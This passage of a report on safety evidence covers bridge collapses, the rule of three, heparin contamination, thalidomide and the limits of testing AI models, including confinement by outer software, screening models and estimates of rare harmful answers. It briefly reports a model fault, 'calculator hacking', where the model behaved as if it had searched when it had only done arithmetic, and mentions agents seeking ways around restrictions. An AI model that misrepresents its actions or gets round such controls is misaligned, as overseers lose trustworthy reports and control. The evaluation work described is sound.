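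Stress grows in proportion to size in both arches and beams. A stone arch has far more spare strength, because its stones are squeezed together and stone resists squeezing very well, whereas bending also stretches one side of a beam. Galileo missed this difference when he applied a correct law for beams to palaces and temples, which usually fail in another way, and concluded that nobody could build enormous ones.

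A builder who has only experience to go on cannot tell whether a rule that has worked at 5, 10 and 15 metres will stop working at 20 metres or at 600.

### Bridges that outgrew their rules

Builders of iron and steel bridges had much less room for error than masons. Brady's *The 30-year failure cycle* summarises a 1977 study in which the engineers Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker examined 143 structural accidents. In several of the worst, engineers had followed the accepted method for a well-established type of bridge, but an effect that was secondary in the early examples became decisive as bridges of that type got larger.

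An effect that grows with size can stay hidden for a long time. Suppose one uses 1 per cent of a bridge's strength and increases with the square of the span. At three times the span it uses 9 per cent, which would probably go unnoticed, and at ten times the span it uses 100 per cent.

The railway bridge over the River Dee at Chester was the longest of a kind that joined cast-iron beams end to end and braced them with wrought-iron ties. It spanned almost 100 feet, although a single casting rarely exceeded 30 feet. The ties also squeezed and bent the beams, although engineers thought of them as extra security. The engineer Henry Petroski reports in American Scientist (2004) that the government inspector disliked the design and more or less admitted passing it because so many similar bridges seemed to be working. In 1847, soon after workers added gravel to the roadbed, a beam twisted sideways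 and the bridge fell.

Engineers designed the Quebec Bridge to have the longest cantilever span in the world, almost 100 feet longer than that of the Forth Bridge in Scotland. In 1907, during construction, members under compression buckled and the bridge collapsed, killing 75 of the 86 workers on it. The span's length was one cause, but a royal commission also found the project disorganised, and the chief consulting engineer had never visited the site.

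The Tay Bridge in Scotland fits the pattern less well. In 1879 a storm blew its highest girders into the river, along with a train carrying 75 passengers. The bridge was the longest in the world, but none of its spans was longer than engineers were used to. Its designer, Thomas Bouch, had allowed for perhaps a fifth of that night's wind force, and the president of the court of inquiry also blamed poor construction and maintenance. The wind was outside the range the design allowed for, and the bridge was too weak even for a less ambitious design.

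Tacoma Narrows, a suspension bridge in Washington State, is the clearest case. It had the third longest suspended span of its time, so its length was within experience, but its designer, Leon Moisseiff, had made it unusually narrow and light. It was 72 times as long as it was wide, more than double the ratio of the George Washington Bridge in New York. Its deck weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000 for the George Washington. In 1940 a wind of 42 miles per hour set it swinging until it broke.

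Earlier engineers had known about this danger. Wind had wrecked suspension bridges since 1818, and in the 1850s John Roebling and his contemporaries stiffened their decks with trusses and extra cables. According to Brady, this worked so well that by the 1900s aerodynamic failure seemed remote, and designers gradually left the stiffening out. Sibly and Walker wrote that over the years engineers forgot the basis of their methods and the limits within which those methods were valid, until one of them "simply extended the design method once too often". (Building codes are one way to keep such limits on record.) There were also warnings in the years before the collapse, when several new suspension bridges moved unexpectedly in the wind.

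The accidents happened about thirty years apart, in 1847, 1879, 1907, 1940 and, with two steel box-girder bridges, around 1970. Sibly and Walker tentatively suggested that this might be the time it takes one generation of engineers to lose touch with the next. The evidence for a cycle is thin. Five dates selected from 143 accidents can easily look regular. Petroski thought a cable-stayed bridge was likely to collapse around 2000, but that did not happen, and he put two footbridges in the sequence instead. Cable-stayed bridges did have trouble with vibrating cables, and engineers responded by fitting dampers.

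The footbridges are better evidence for the mechanism than for the timing. Before the Passerelle Solferino opened in Paris in 1999, 150 people danced on it to a beat chosen to expose dangerous vibrations. It still swayed on its first day, and the authorities closed it. London's Millennium Bridge closed three days after it opened in June 2000. According to the American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC 2006), the bridge's designers had assumed that walkers load a bridge only vertically, but each step also pushes slightly to the side. When the deck began to sway, people fell into step to keep their balance, which made it sway more. Nobody had needed to consider this on shorter, stiffer footbridges.

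All of these engineers could have listed the conditions in which their type of bridge had worked, but they mostly measured those conditions in the wrong quantities. Only a handful of physical dimensions matter for a bridge, yet engineers learned which ones only after a collapse or a near miss.

### The envelope of a general-purpose AI system

No comparable list exists for a frontier AI system, because its users can type anything. If a model reads text in fragments drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible inputs only twenty fragments long. A bridge can also meet endless combinations of load, but engineers don't need to test them all, because a beam that holds 10 tonnes and 20 tonnes will also hold 15. Nobody has found a similar scale for requests to a model, on which the responses to two requests predict the response to one between them. A classifier labelled the MIT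 students' painted turtle as a rifle, though the turtle differed from an ordinary toy turtle only in its surface pattern.

In *AI and World Models*, Worden (2026) concludes that passing a test shows only that a neural network can pass that test. He imagines a program that multiplies by looking up answers in an enormous table of unknown origin. It may get 120 multiplications right and the next one wrong, because nothing connects the entries. People trust a pocket calculator because engineers can prove that its procedure works for any pair of numbers, and tests only confirm that they built it correctly.

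Worden goes too far when he writes that engineers have always understood the devices they make, since medieval masons did not in the sense he needs. A language model also differs from his table because it can often answer new questions, which it could not do if its answers were unrelated to one another. Evaluators can test a model on a random sample of the requests people actually send and estimate how often it fails on such requests. However, the estimate holds only while the requests stay the same, and people keep finding new uses for a general system. In Cartwright's terms, the trained model may be a fixed arrangement, but its surroundings are not stable and it has little shielding from them.

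Tasks can also go beyond the range that tests cover. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, rates them by the length of the tasks they can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The paper put this at around 110 minutes for models such as OpenAI's o3. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes how METR enlarged its collection in January 2026 from 170 tasks to 228, and increased the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By May it needed even longer tasks, and when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its public chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

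Estimates for the strongest models were already uncertain below that ceiling, partly because nobody knows exactly how long the tasks take people. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), one correction for this lowers the 50 per cent time horizons of frontier models by about 30 per cent, but METR could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60 per cent.

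Task length may also be the wrong quantity to measure, as span was at Tacoma Narrows. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight, and only about two minutes for making coffee in a real kitchen. Even within the test collection, some property other than length must help determine which tasks a model can do. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

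The ceiling means that evaluators can no longer measure one limit of what the newest models can do. It does not show that the models are dangerous, because time horizons measure ability, not harm. A 50 per cent success rate is also little help to someone who needs a reliable system. METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon because measuring one accurately would take many more tasks, most of them very short, but it expects the trend at that level to be similar.

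### Confining the product

A company can build a product that uses a model for one narrow purpose and test it for that purpose. The software engineer David Parnas recommends something close to this in *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, published in Communications of the ACM. He thinks that programmers should document the conditions under which a program works, and that a trustworthy program warns users when they go outside those conditions. He also gives an example of simplifying a task so that a machine can do it. A laboratory had to build a robot that would find tools for assembly-line workers, who tossed them into a box after use. The robot could not pick out a tool from the heap, so the engineers had the workers hand each tool to the robot, which put it in the box and recorded its location.

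Something has to enforce the narrow use. Worden gives the example of the steam locomotive, a complicated machine that rails keep away from streets, fields and beaches. Its safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that it is safe enough for a stated use) can therefore leave those places out. An AI product needs an outer device that can block any of the model's outputs, and its safety case has to rest on that device. Worden adds that people must understand the device well enough to predict its behaviour.

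Methods for keeping an AI model within tested limits vary in strength. The weakest is a written instruction to discuss only, say, train tickets, because the model receives it as more text and nobody can predict how it will respond. A second model that screens the first one's answers adds protection, but it can also receive inputs it wasn't tested on. Ordinary software that restricts what the model can do is stronger. If a program only lets a model sort letters into five trays, no request can make it send money, and the worst result is a letter in the wrong tray. All of these methods are less reliable against an agent that actively looks for ways around its restrictions.

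Confinement in the sorting program limits the kinds of harm that are possible, but it does not make the permitted choices correct. If the five trays decide which patients see a doctor first, the outer program will pass on even a fatal mistake, so the developer must still test the model on cases like those it will meet. For products that give advice or act on the internet, the outer device would have to judge how words and actions affect people. Worden accepts that this requires a model of human society, which nobody has built. Worden and Parnas both argue from principle and anecdote, not from the record of confined products in use.

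Confinement also belongs to the product rather than the model inside it, and the same model may be used in both a ticket office and a general assistant. If the model is open-weight, meaning the developer has published its trained parameters, anyone can run it without the outer program. Even a company that keeps control of its model has a reason to loosen the confinement, since customers will pay for a system that does more. After a year without trouble, the developer of the ticket assistant may let it issue refunds, and later let it read customers' email. Each step would look like a small change from the last, much as each new suspension bridge before 1940 was only a little lighter than those already standing.

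## Stable units and the counting of safety evidence

A year without trouble is evidence about the ticket assistant's next year only if the assistant and the requests it receives stay much the same. Every safety record has this limit, but it is less of a problem for drugs and appliances because they come as repeatable units, items alike enough that experience with some is evidence about the others. Aspirin tablets are so similar that doctors can learn about a country's whole supply from the patients who have already taken the drug.

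Statisticians call items exchangeable if shuffling them would not change what anyone expects of them. A pharmacist who has no reason to think the tenth tablet in a bottle differs from the fiftieth judges the tablets exchangeable, and can use the results from those already taken to predict how the rest will work. Counting successes cannot replace this judgement, because a thousand good tablets are a poor guide to the next one if it comes from a different factory.

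Every item also belongs to many groups with different records, which philosophers call the reference class problem. A man of 70 with severe liver disease is an adult, a pensioner and a liver patient. If his doctor relied on the record of adults in general, he would get too much modafinil, since the manufacturer halves the dose for patients like him. But the group that matches him in every respect has only one member and no record, so someone has to decide which differences matter.

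The philosopher of science John Norton holds that no general rule determines when we can infer from some cases to all, and that facts about the particular subject justify the inference. A chemist who finds that a few samples of bismuth melt at 271 °C can conclude that all bismuth does, because samples of a pure element share a melting point. The same form of argument fails for wax, because "wax" is a name for many different mixtures. Critics object that people learned the chemistry by induction too, so it needs the same kind of justification, and so on without end. Norton's view still works well as a practical guide to atheoretical technologies. People can rely on aspirin's record without knowing why aspirin works, as long as they know that the tablets are alike, which manufacturers can ensure.

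### The rule of three

Even when the units are perfectly alike, a clean record leaves room for failures. Suppose that every trial has the same chance *p* of failing, and that the trials are independent, so that the result of one does not change the odds for the next. The chance that *n* trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record, set this chance at 5 per cent:

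(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, *n* trials without a failure would happen less than one time in twenty. This makes 3/*n* the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate when no failures have occurred. This shortcut is known as the rule of three. The true rate may be far lower or even zero, so the bound is not an estimate of it. One failure in the *n* trials raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

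If 1,500 people try a drug and none has a certain serious reaction, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the reaction's rate at 3/1,500, or 1 in 500. If a million people then take the drug, up to 2,000 could have the reaction. A reaction that affects 1 person in 10,000 has an 86 per cent chance of not appearing in the trial, which is one reason regulators keep watching drugs after approval. Edward Stone's 50 or so patients were too few to rule out the possibility that willow bark harmed 1 person in 17.

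### One failure in a billion hours

Some machines have to be much safer than that. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, write that the requirement most often quoted for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. They do not think this is excessive, because in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system that just met it would still have about a 10 per cent chance of failing once, and each aircraft has many such systems.

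Demonstrating a failure rate of one per billion hours takes three billion hours without a failure, according to the rule of three. That is about 342,000 years of operation for one machine, or 342 years each for a thousand machines.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by another route. They imagined an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's reliability and watches it run for *t*₀ hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another *t* hours is then

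*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

The observer therefore has only an even chance of seeing as many more trouble-free hours as he has already seen. After 1,000 trouble-free hours, the chance of another million is about 1 in 1,000. An even chance of another billion requires a billion trouble-free hours first. An observer who starts out confident needs less testing, but his conclusion then rests mainly on what he already believed, and he needs good grounds for that belief.

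Butler and Finelli (1991), of NASA's Langley Research Center, calculated in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* how long it would take to see a failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single unit would run for an average of 1,141,550 years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 units at once would shorten the wait to 114 years, but because of the cost of such systems, testers can rarely run more than ten.

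Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. The first is to remove faults as they are found and extrapolate the improvement. For one experimental program, they estimated that reaching the target would mean removing 17 faults, and that finding the last would take 42 years even if the tests ran a thousand times faster than normal use. The second is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide each output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the program runs once a second, the chance of the majority being wrong within an hour is about 1 in 100 million, provided the versions fail independently. If they tend to fail together, it could be as high as 1 in 100. Showing that the versions fail independently takes about as much testing as the shortcut was supposed to save.

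Cars have a less demanding target, but showing that they meet it still takes a lot of driving. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, estimated how much driverless cars would need. Crashes on American roads killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a company would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars did no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Showing that the cars were a fifth safer than human drivers would take billions of miles. If the company changed the software along the way, it would also have to argue that the earlier miles still counted.

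These calculations limit what people can prove in advance, but a machine may be very reliable without any proof. American telephone switches reportedly kept to their limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large failure in January 1990. The British Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320, which depends on its flight software, although *Design for Validation* quotes the authority's head of avionics admitting that it could not fully verify that software.

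In such cases regulators rely on the designer's history with similar products. Littlewood and Strigini thought this helped less than people suppose. If a company's method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and nobody had grounds for an opinion beforehand, the chance that it succeeds again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After five successes, the chance of failure is still one in seven. Even this estimate assumes that the next product belongs in the same reference class as the earlier ones, and software engineers have no accepted measure of how similar two programs are.

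Repairs raise a similar difficulty. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error about once every 5,000 years of running. A repair may remove one of these faults and introduce a worse one. To be confident that it has not, engineers have to run the repaired program for a long time, as they would a new one.

### How factories keep units alike

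A drug manufacturer keeps units alike by fixing the ingredients and production steps and testing samples from every batch against a written specification. It also numbers the batches so that it can trace a bad one. In the United States, many specifications come from the United States Pharmacopeia (USP), a standards body that publishes a "monograph" of required tests for each drug. Passing these tests is evidence that a tablet made today is like the tablets patients took in trials decades ago, but the tests cover only the properties that somebody thought to check.

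Heparin is a blood thinner that manufacturers extract mainly from the intestines of pigs. American hospitals began using it in the 1940s, and it received a USP monograph in 1950. The main check was whether a sample slowed clotting as much as a known standard did. *Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin* explains that this was a sound check of purity only if contamination made a sample weaker.

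In 2007 and 2008 some patients who received heparin had sudden reactions resembling a severe allergy, and some of them died. The heparin had come from China and contained oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, a chemically altered form of a common dietary supplement. Like heparin, it slows clotting. Janet Woodcock, who directed the Food and Drug Administration's drug centre, told reporters that the substance "appears to be heparin when subjected to standard tests", according to BioPharm International. *Crude Heparin Preparations Unveil the Presence of Structurally Diverse Oversulfated Contaminants* later concluded that someone had added such compounds on purpose, early in production.

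*Heparins Sourced From Bovine and Porcine Mucosa Gain Exclusive Monographs* gives 81 deaths from contaminated heparin, while USP mentions reports of nearly 150. Both numbers are small compared with the number of people exposed. In *Contaminated Heparin and Outcomes after Cardiac Surgery*, Kaiser, Ben Abdallah and colleagues (2014) think it likely that millions of American patients received the contaminated drug. Even if only a million did, 150 deaths would be about 1 in 6,700 patients. At that rate, a hospital that gave the drug to 1,000 patients would probably have seen no deaths and had no reason for alarm.

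The contaminated batches also differed from one another. Researchers in Brazil found the same contaminant in heparin at their hospital, at about 5 per cent by mass, yet none of their patients reacted. In laboratory tests, it did not trigger the process that lowers blood pressure. The researchers suspected that it had changed chemically during transport or storage. A doctor who relied on that hospital's experience would have judged the contaminant harmless.

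The recall removed the contaminated heparin but left American hospitals short of an essential drug. PharmTech's *Inside USP Heparin Monographs Further Revised* reports that in June 2008 USP added two tests that could detect the contaminant. One of them determines a molecule's structure from its response to a magnetic field. USP's chief executive said at the time that monographs test for known impurities from manufacture or decay, and that no procedure can easily detect every adulterant.

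In Norton's terms, the clotting test had been good evidence because of the local fact that nothing else in the supply behaved like heparin. The adulterators made this false by adding a contaminant that passed the test. Chemists found the contaminant because they knew heparin's structure. So a theory of what a unit is made of can protect a record of safe use, even when there is no theory of how the unit works.

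### Copies of a model

Every copy of an AI model has exactly the same parameters (the numbers set by training), so the copies are more alike than any two pills. If a tester finds that one copy will explain how to make a poison, she knows that all the others will too. A doctor who sees one patient react badly to a drug learns much less about how the next patient will react.

Because the copies are alike, they do not fail independently. A request that makes one copy fail will tend to make them all fail. This is a common-cause failure, in which many units fail at once for a shared reason. The long-run average number of failures is still the failure rate times the number of uses, but many failures may occur close together when a harmful request becomes popular.

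People query language models billions of times a day, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). If testers run a model 100,000 times and see no failures, the rule of three puts the ceiling on its failure rate at 3 in 100,000, which still allows about 30,000 failures in a billion uses. Ordinary test scores can hide large differences at this scale, since two models with similar scores may differ tenfold in expected failures (*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, 2026).

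The figure of 30,000 is too low if the test runs are not independent draws from what users will ask. Suppose the testers got 100,000 answers by putting each of 1,000 requests to the model 100 times. If failure depends mostly on the request, the ceiling is nearer 3 in 1,000, or three million failures in a billion uses.

Testing each request only once has the opposite weakness, because a language model chooses its words partly at random. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five smaller models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most predictable answer to each request, it answered 1.6 per cent of them harmfully. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74 per cent of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. Rewording a request, even without trying to trick the model, could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

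It is also unclear what should count as the unit. Users interact with a model together with the developer's standing instructions, the tools it can operate and the filters around it, and a change to any of these can change its behaviour. Companies that build products on another firm's model may not control that model. Unlike an aspirin tablet, which its manufacturer cannot alter after sale, an AI system can be changed by outside updates after it is approved. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, observe that such updates undermine the assumption that the approved system stays the same.

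Developers also replace models quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in 2026 that the median time a model led its index of capabilities was about seven weeks. This figure reflects turnover at the frontier, and models stay in use for longer because companies keep offering them after they lose the lead. People can still learn a lot about each model. One with a billion uses a day would reach three billion in three days. If someone could check every answer and found no failures, that would be enough to support a bound of one failure in a billion under the rule of three. Aircraft engineers have never had evidence that quickly. But this evidence would come from use after release, so any failures would affect real people.

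How far one model's record applies to its successor can partly be measured. In OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured 20 kinds of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four successive models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The rate of disallowed content about self-harm changed little, from 5.6 per 100,000 replies to 5.5, 5.0 and 3.7, while the rate of hateful content went from 11.4 to 38.0, 17.8 and 39.0. The typical rate also varied more while a single model was in service than between one model and the next, though OpenAI was adjusting the models' instructions during those periods.

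To forecast such rates before release, Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an older model, replaced its last reply with one written by the new model, and counted the misbehaviour. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rates they later measured. But for GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming the rates would stay the same as GPT-5.2's. It did better mainly on the kinds of misbehaviour whose rates had changed by half or more. For ordinary faults, then, successive models can be fairly good evidence about each other.

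Records of earlier models are worse evidence about new faults. GPT-5.1 had a new fault that the researchers call calculator hacking, in which the model used its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. Records of GPT-5 could not have included this fault, but a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1 would have revealed it before release. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of the error to differences between their test setup and the real service. The model was the same in both, so identical parameters were not enough to make the test a fair sample of real use.

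### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

This method will usually miss very rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues sampled about 700,000 replies from GPT-5.4 in service and could rule out only new kinds of misbehaviour more common than about 3 in 100,000. That limit is well above the one given by the rule of three, partly because they assumed their audit would reliably notice a new kind only after ten examples.

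Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to get more from each test by measuring the probability that a request produces a harmful answer, rather than only recording whether it did. This probability can be above zero even if every answer so far was harmless. They then extrapolate from the riskiest requests in a sample. In their data, the negative logarithm of the highest probability tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. For example, if the riskiest of 100 requests has a 0.01 per cent chance of a harmful answer and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 0.1 per cent chance, the negative logarithm has fallen from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Applying the same factor again at each tenfold increase gives about 0.6 per cent for the riskiest of 10,000 requests and 2 per cent for the riskiest of 100,000.

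The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across their tests of the riskiest request, about a third of the forecasts underestimated the risk. Jones and colleagues assume that the test requests come from the same distribution as the later ones, and they acknowledge that people who want to misuse a model will adapt. They expect the method to work for billions of requests, but their largest extrapolation was about a thousandfold and no one has checked the method at that larger scale. Bridge builders also had rules that fitted every span they had tried, but that did not guarantee the rules would hold for longer spans.

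Angell and colleagues make the rare event common and then correct for having done so. They alter a model's internal activity to produce an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. They sample from this version and multiply each harmful answer by a weight:

weight = (chance of the answer from the original model) / (chance of the answer from the version sampled)

If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. With this technique, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000, and the estimates matched those from ordinary sampling that used 10 to 20 times as many samples. The technique requires access to the model's internals. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples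 from the original model alone, without building a second version. As the answers develop, the method spends more of the sampling budget on openings that look likely to end badly.

All of these methods need someone to specify beforehand which failure to look for. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the chance that the next test will reveal a kind of failure not yet seen. Ecologists face the same problem when they ask whether the next animal they catch will belong to a new species. If many of the species found so far have turned up only once, there are probably more to come. The method gives an upper limit on this chance that stays valid however often testers check it, so they can stop testing as soon as the limit is low enough. On a collection of about 5,000 sessions with coding assistants,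 which the researchers sorted into 538 kinds of failure, it took around 3,000 sessions on average just to bring the limit below 10 per cent.

The guarantee depends on drawing the test tasks at random from the tasks users will bring. Li and colleagues can correct for a difference between the two if they know its size. For instance, if testers try coding tasks twice as often as users will, each new failure on such a task counts half. If the failure rate could change arbitrarily from one trial to the next, they write, the problem would be "hopeless", because past trials would carry no information about future ones. A general-purpose model falls between these cases. Its developers know what people asked last month but can only guess what people will ask once the model has new tools.

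## Fast and visible feedback

The rule of three assumes that somebody recognises every failure. In ordinary use people miss many failures, and these look like successes in the records. Before people can correct a harmful technology, the harm has to occur, someone has to notice it, someone has to trace it to the right cause, and the news has to reach people who can act. Feedback lag is the time between a harmful use and the moment someone recognises the harm and its cause. It covers the first three steps but not the last, which can add years.

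Feedback can fail at any step. Arsenic built up in orchard soil for decades before it stunted the trees. Doctors who bled their patients saw many of them die but blamed the illness. In Brazil, leprosy patients who take thalidomide sometimes share it with people who do not know that it causes birth defects. Vargesson (2015), in *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, reports a new generation of children harmed by the drug there, about half a century after doctors identified it as the cause.

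### Kind and wicked environments

Psychologists who study expert judgement have asked when experience teaches people the truth. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, retell the story of an early twentieth-century New York doctor who was known for diagnosing typhoid early. He felt each patient's tongue and predicted typhoid, and he was always right because he was carrying the disease from one patient to the next on his hands.

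Robin Hogarth uses the term "wicked learning environment" for one in which feedback is poor, misleading or missing. In a kind environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful, and it links each outcome to the action that produced it. The difference depends on how well the setting where people learn matches the setting where they apply the lesson. An employer who hires by a test sees how the high scorers perform but never finds out how the rejected applicants would have done. If the new recruits also get excellent mentors, their good work will make the test look better than it is. A larger sample reduces random error but may not correct a systematic mismatch like this one. Drug researchers had such a mismatch before thalidomide because they usually screened drugs on mice, which are less sensitive to thalidomide than rabbits and monkeys are.

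Misleading feedback can also make people give up something useful. A manager who drops a new process after one bad result never learns whether it would have worked the next time.

Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein had studied people with impressive intuitive skill, such as fire commanders. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that experience produces reliable judgement only if what people can observe has a stable relationship to what happens next, and if they get long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Nurses in neonatal intensive care work under these conditions, and some can tell that a baby is developing a dangerous infection before blood tests show it. Long-term political forecasting doesn't meet the conditions, and in one large study experts did no better at it than ordinary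 newspaper readers.

A person may get reliable feedback on one part of a job but not on another. Kahneman and Klein mention psychotherapists, who see the short-term results of their work but get delayed, sparse and ambiguous feedback on the long-term results. Success at the short-term tasks can make them overconfident about the long-term ones, and their confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. Similarly, a doctor who prescribes a new sedative soon learns whether her patients sleep, but she may never hear about harm that appears years later or in someone else.

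### Thalidomide

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sleeping pill in 1957. It also relieved nausea, so doctors gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. It went on sale in 46 countries and was advertised as completely safe.

Thalidomide harms an embryo only during a short period of early pregnancy. Lenz and Knapp (1962), in *Die Thalidomid-Embryopathie*, put this period between the 27th and the 40th day after conception, and Vargesson puts it about a week earlier. Women who took the drug only in later months had healthy babies, which falsely reassured their doctors. When the drug did cause damage, nobody could see it until birth, more than seven months later.

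In 1960 the doctors Kosenow and Pfeiffer described a new type of malformation. In its best-known form, phocomelia, the long bones of the arm are missing and the hand grows almost directly from the shoulder. *Teratology*, a review of research on birth defects, credits the German scientist Wiedemann with the first published warning, in September 1961, that such cases were increasing. The cause was still unknown. Doctors had considered heredity, pollution and nuclear radiation, according to *Helen B. Taussig (1898-1986)*, a profile of the American doctor who later investigated the epidemic.

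The paediatrician Widukind Lenz looked for the cause of the birth defects by visiting the families. Scientific American's *Medical Sleuthing Identified the Dangers of Thalidomide* describes how, on 11 November 1961, the mother of a girl born without arms mentioned that she had taken Contergan, the German brand of thalidomide. The next day, another child's father mentioned it too. By comparing families, Lenz identified the drug as the cause without any theory of how it worked. William McBride in Australia reached the same conclusion independently. Britain withdrew thalidomide in November 1961 and most other countries had done so by 1962, after which the epidemic ended. In 2015, Vargesson still described how the drug damages the embryo as unclear.

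Thalidomide was withdrawn four years after it first went on sale, which is fast compared with most of the cases in this report. But some 10,000 victims had been born by then, according to *Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil*. The damage depends on how many people use a product before the problem is corrected, and thalidomide was one of the best-selling drugs in the world.

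The United States largely escaped thalidomide's birth defects because reports of nerve damage reached Frances Kelsey, the FDA physician responsible for the drug's application. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* describes a letter to the British Medical Journal from Leslie Florence, whose patients had tingling in their feet and later their hands after taking thalidomide for between eight months and two years. The symptoms subsided when they stopped taking the drug. This made attribution fairly easy, because each patient could be compared before and after stopping, which is impossible with a birth defect. Kelsey was worried by the reports and by the possible effects in pregnancy, and she withstood pressure to approve the drug.

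### The arithmetic of attribution

Thalidomide was also easier to identify because almost nothing else causes the same injuries. A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that *n* people use a product and that a fraction *b* of them, the background rate, would suffer a certain harm anyway. On average there will be *nb* cases without any effect of the product, but chance makes the number vary, with a standard deviation of about √(*nb*) when *b* is small. If the product adds a risk *e* for each user, it causes about *ne* more cases. A common though lenient test asks for an excess of two standard deviations:

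*ne* = 2√(*nb*)

Squaring both sides and solving for *n* gives

*n* = 4*b*/*e*²

If 1 in 100 people suffer the harm anyway and the product adds a risk of 1 in 1,000, this comes to 40,000 users. Without the product, about 400 of them would suffer the harm, give or take 20, and the product adds 40 more. Because *e* is squared, a product with half the added risk needs four times as many users before the harm shows.

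The formula gives a misleadingly small number for a harm that almost nothing else causes. *Amelia and phocomelia in Finland* cites an international estimate of 0.62 cases of phocomelia per 100,000 births. With that background rate and an added risk of 1 in 1,000, *n* is only 25, but 25 births would probably include no cases. Detection then depends on how long it takes for any cases to appear. Among 3,000 exposed births, there would be three cases on average and a 95 per cent chance of at least one. Without the drug, 3,000 births would produce about 0.02 cases on average, so even two or three would be alarming.

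In Hamburg in 1961, Lenz and Knapp found the new malformations in 0.17 per cent of all newborns, or about 1 in 590, while other malformations had not become more common. The estimate that puts phocomelia at 0.62 per 100,000 puts amelia, the complete absence of a limb, at 1.41. Hamburg's rate was more than 80 times the two combined, although the comparison is rough because its cases also included children with other defects, such as missing ears. If thalidomide had instead caused the same number of additional cases of a defect that already affected 1 baby in 100, a doctor who attended 1,000 births would have seen about 12 cases instead of the expected 10. By the formula, someone would have had to count cases across about 14,000 births in the city to detect the increase.

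The formula also underestimates the number of users needed, because it treats the background rate as known. If investigators have to estimate that rate from an equally large group of people who did not use the product, they need twice as many people in each group, or 80,000 users in the first example. Even with the calculated number of users, investigators will miss a real signal about half the time by chance. They will also see a false signal for about 2 per cent of harmless products, so a regulator watching thousands of such products will get many false alarms.

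Users may also differ from non-users in ways that affect the outcome and are not due to chance. For instance, women who take a drug to prevent miscarriage are more likely than other women to miscarry, whether or not the drug works. This is the kind of systematic mismatch that Hogarth and colleagues describe, and counting more women will not remove it.

### Diethylstilbestrol and asbestos

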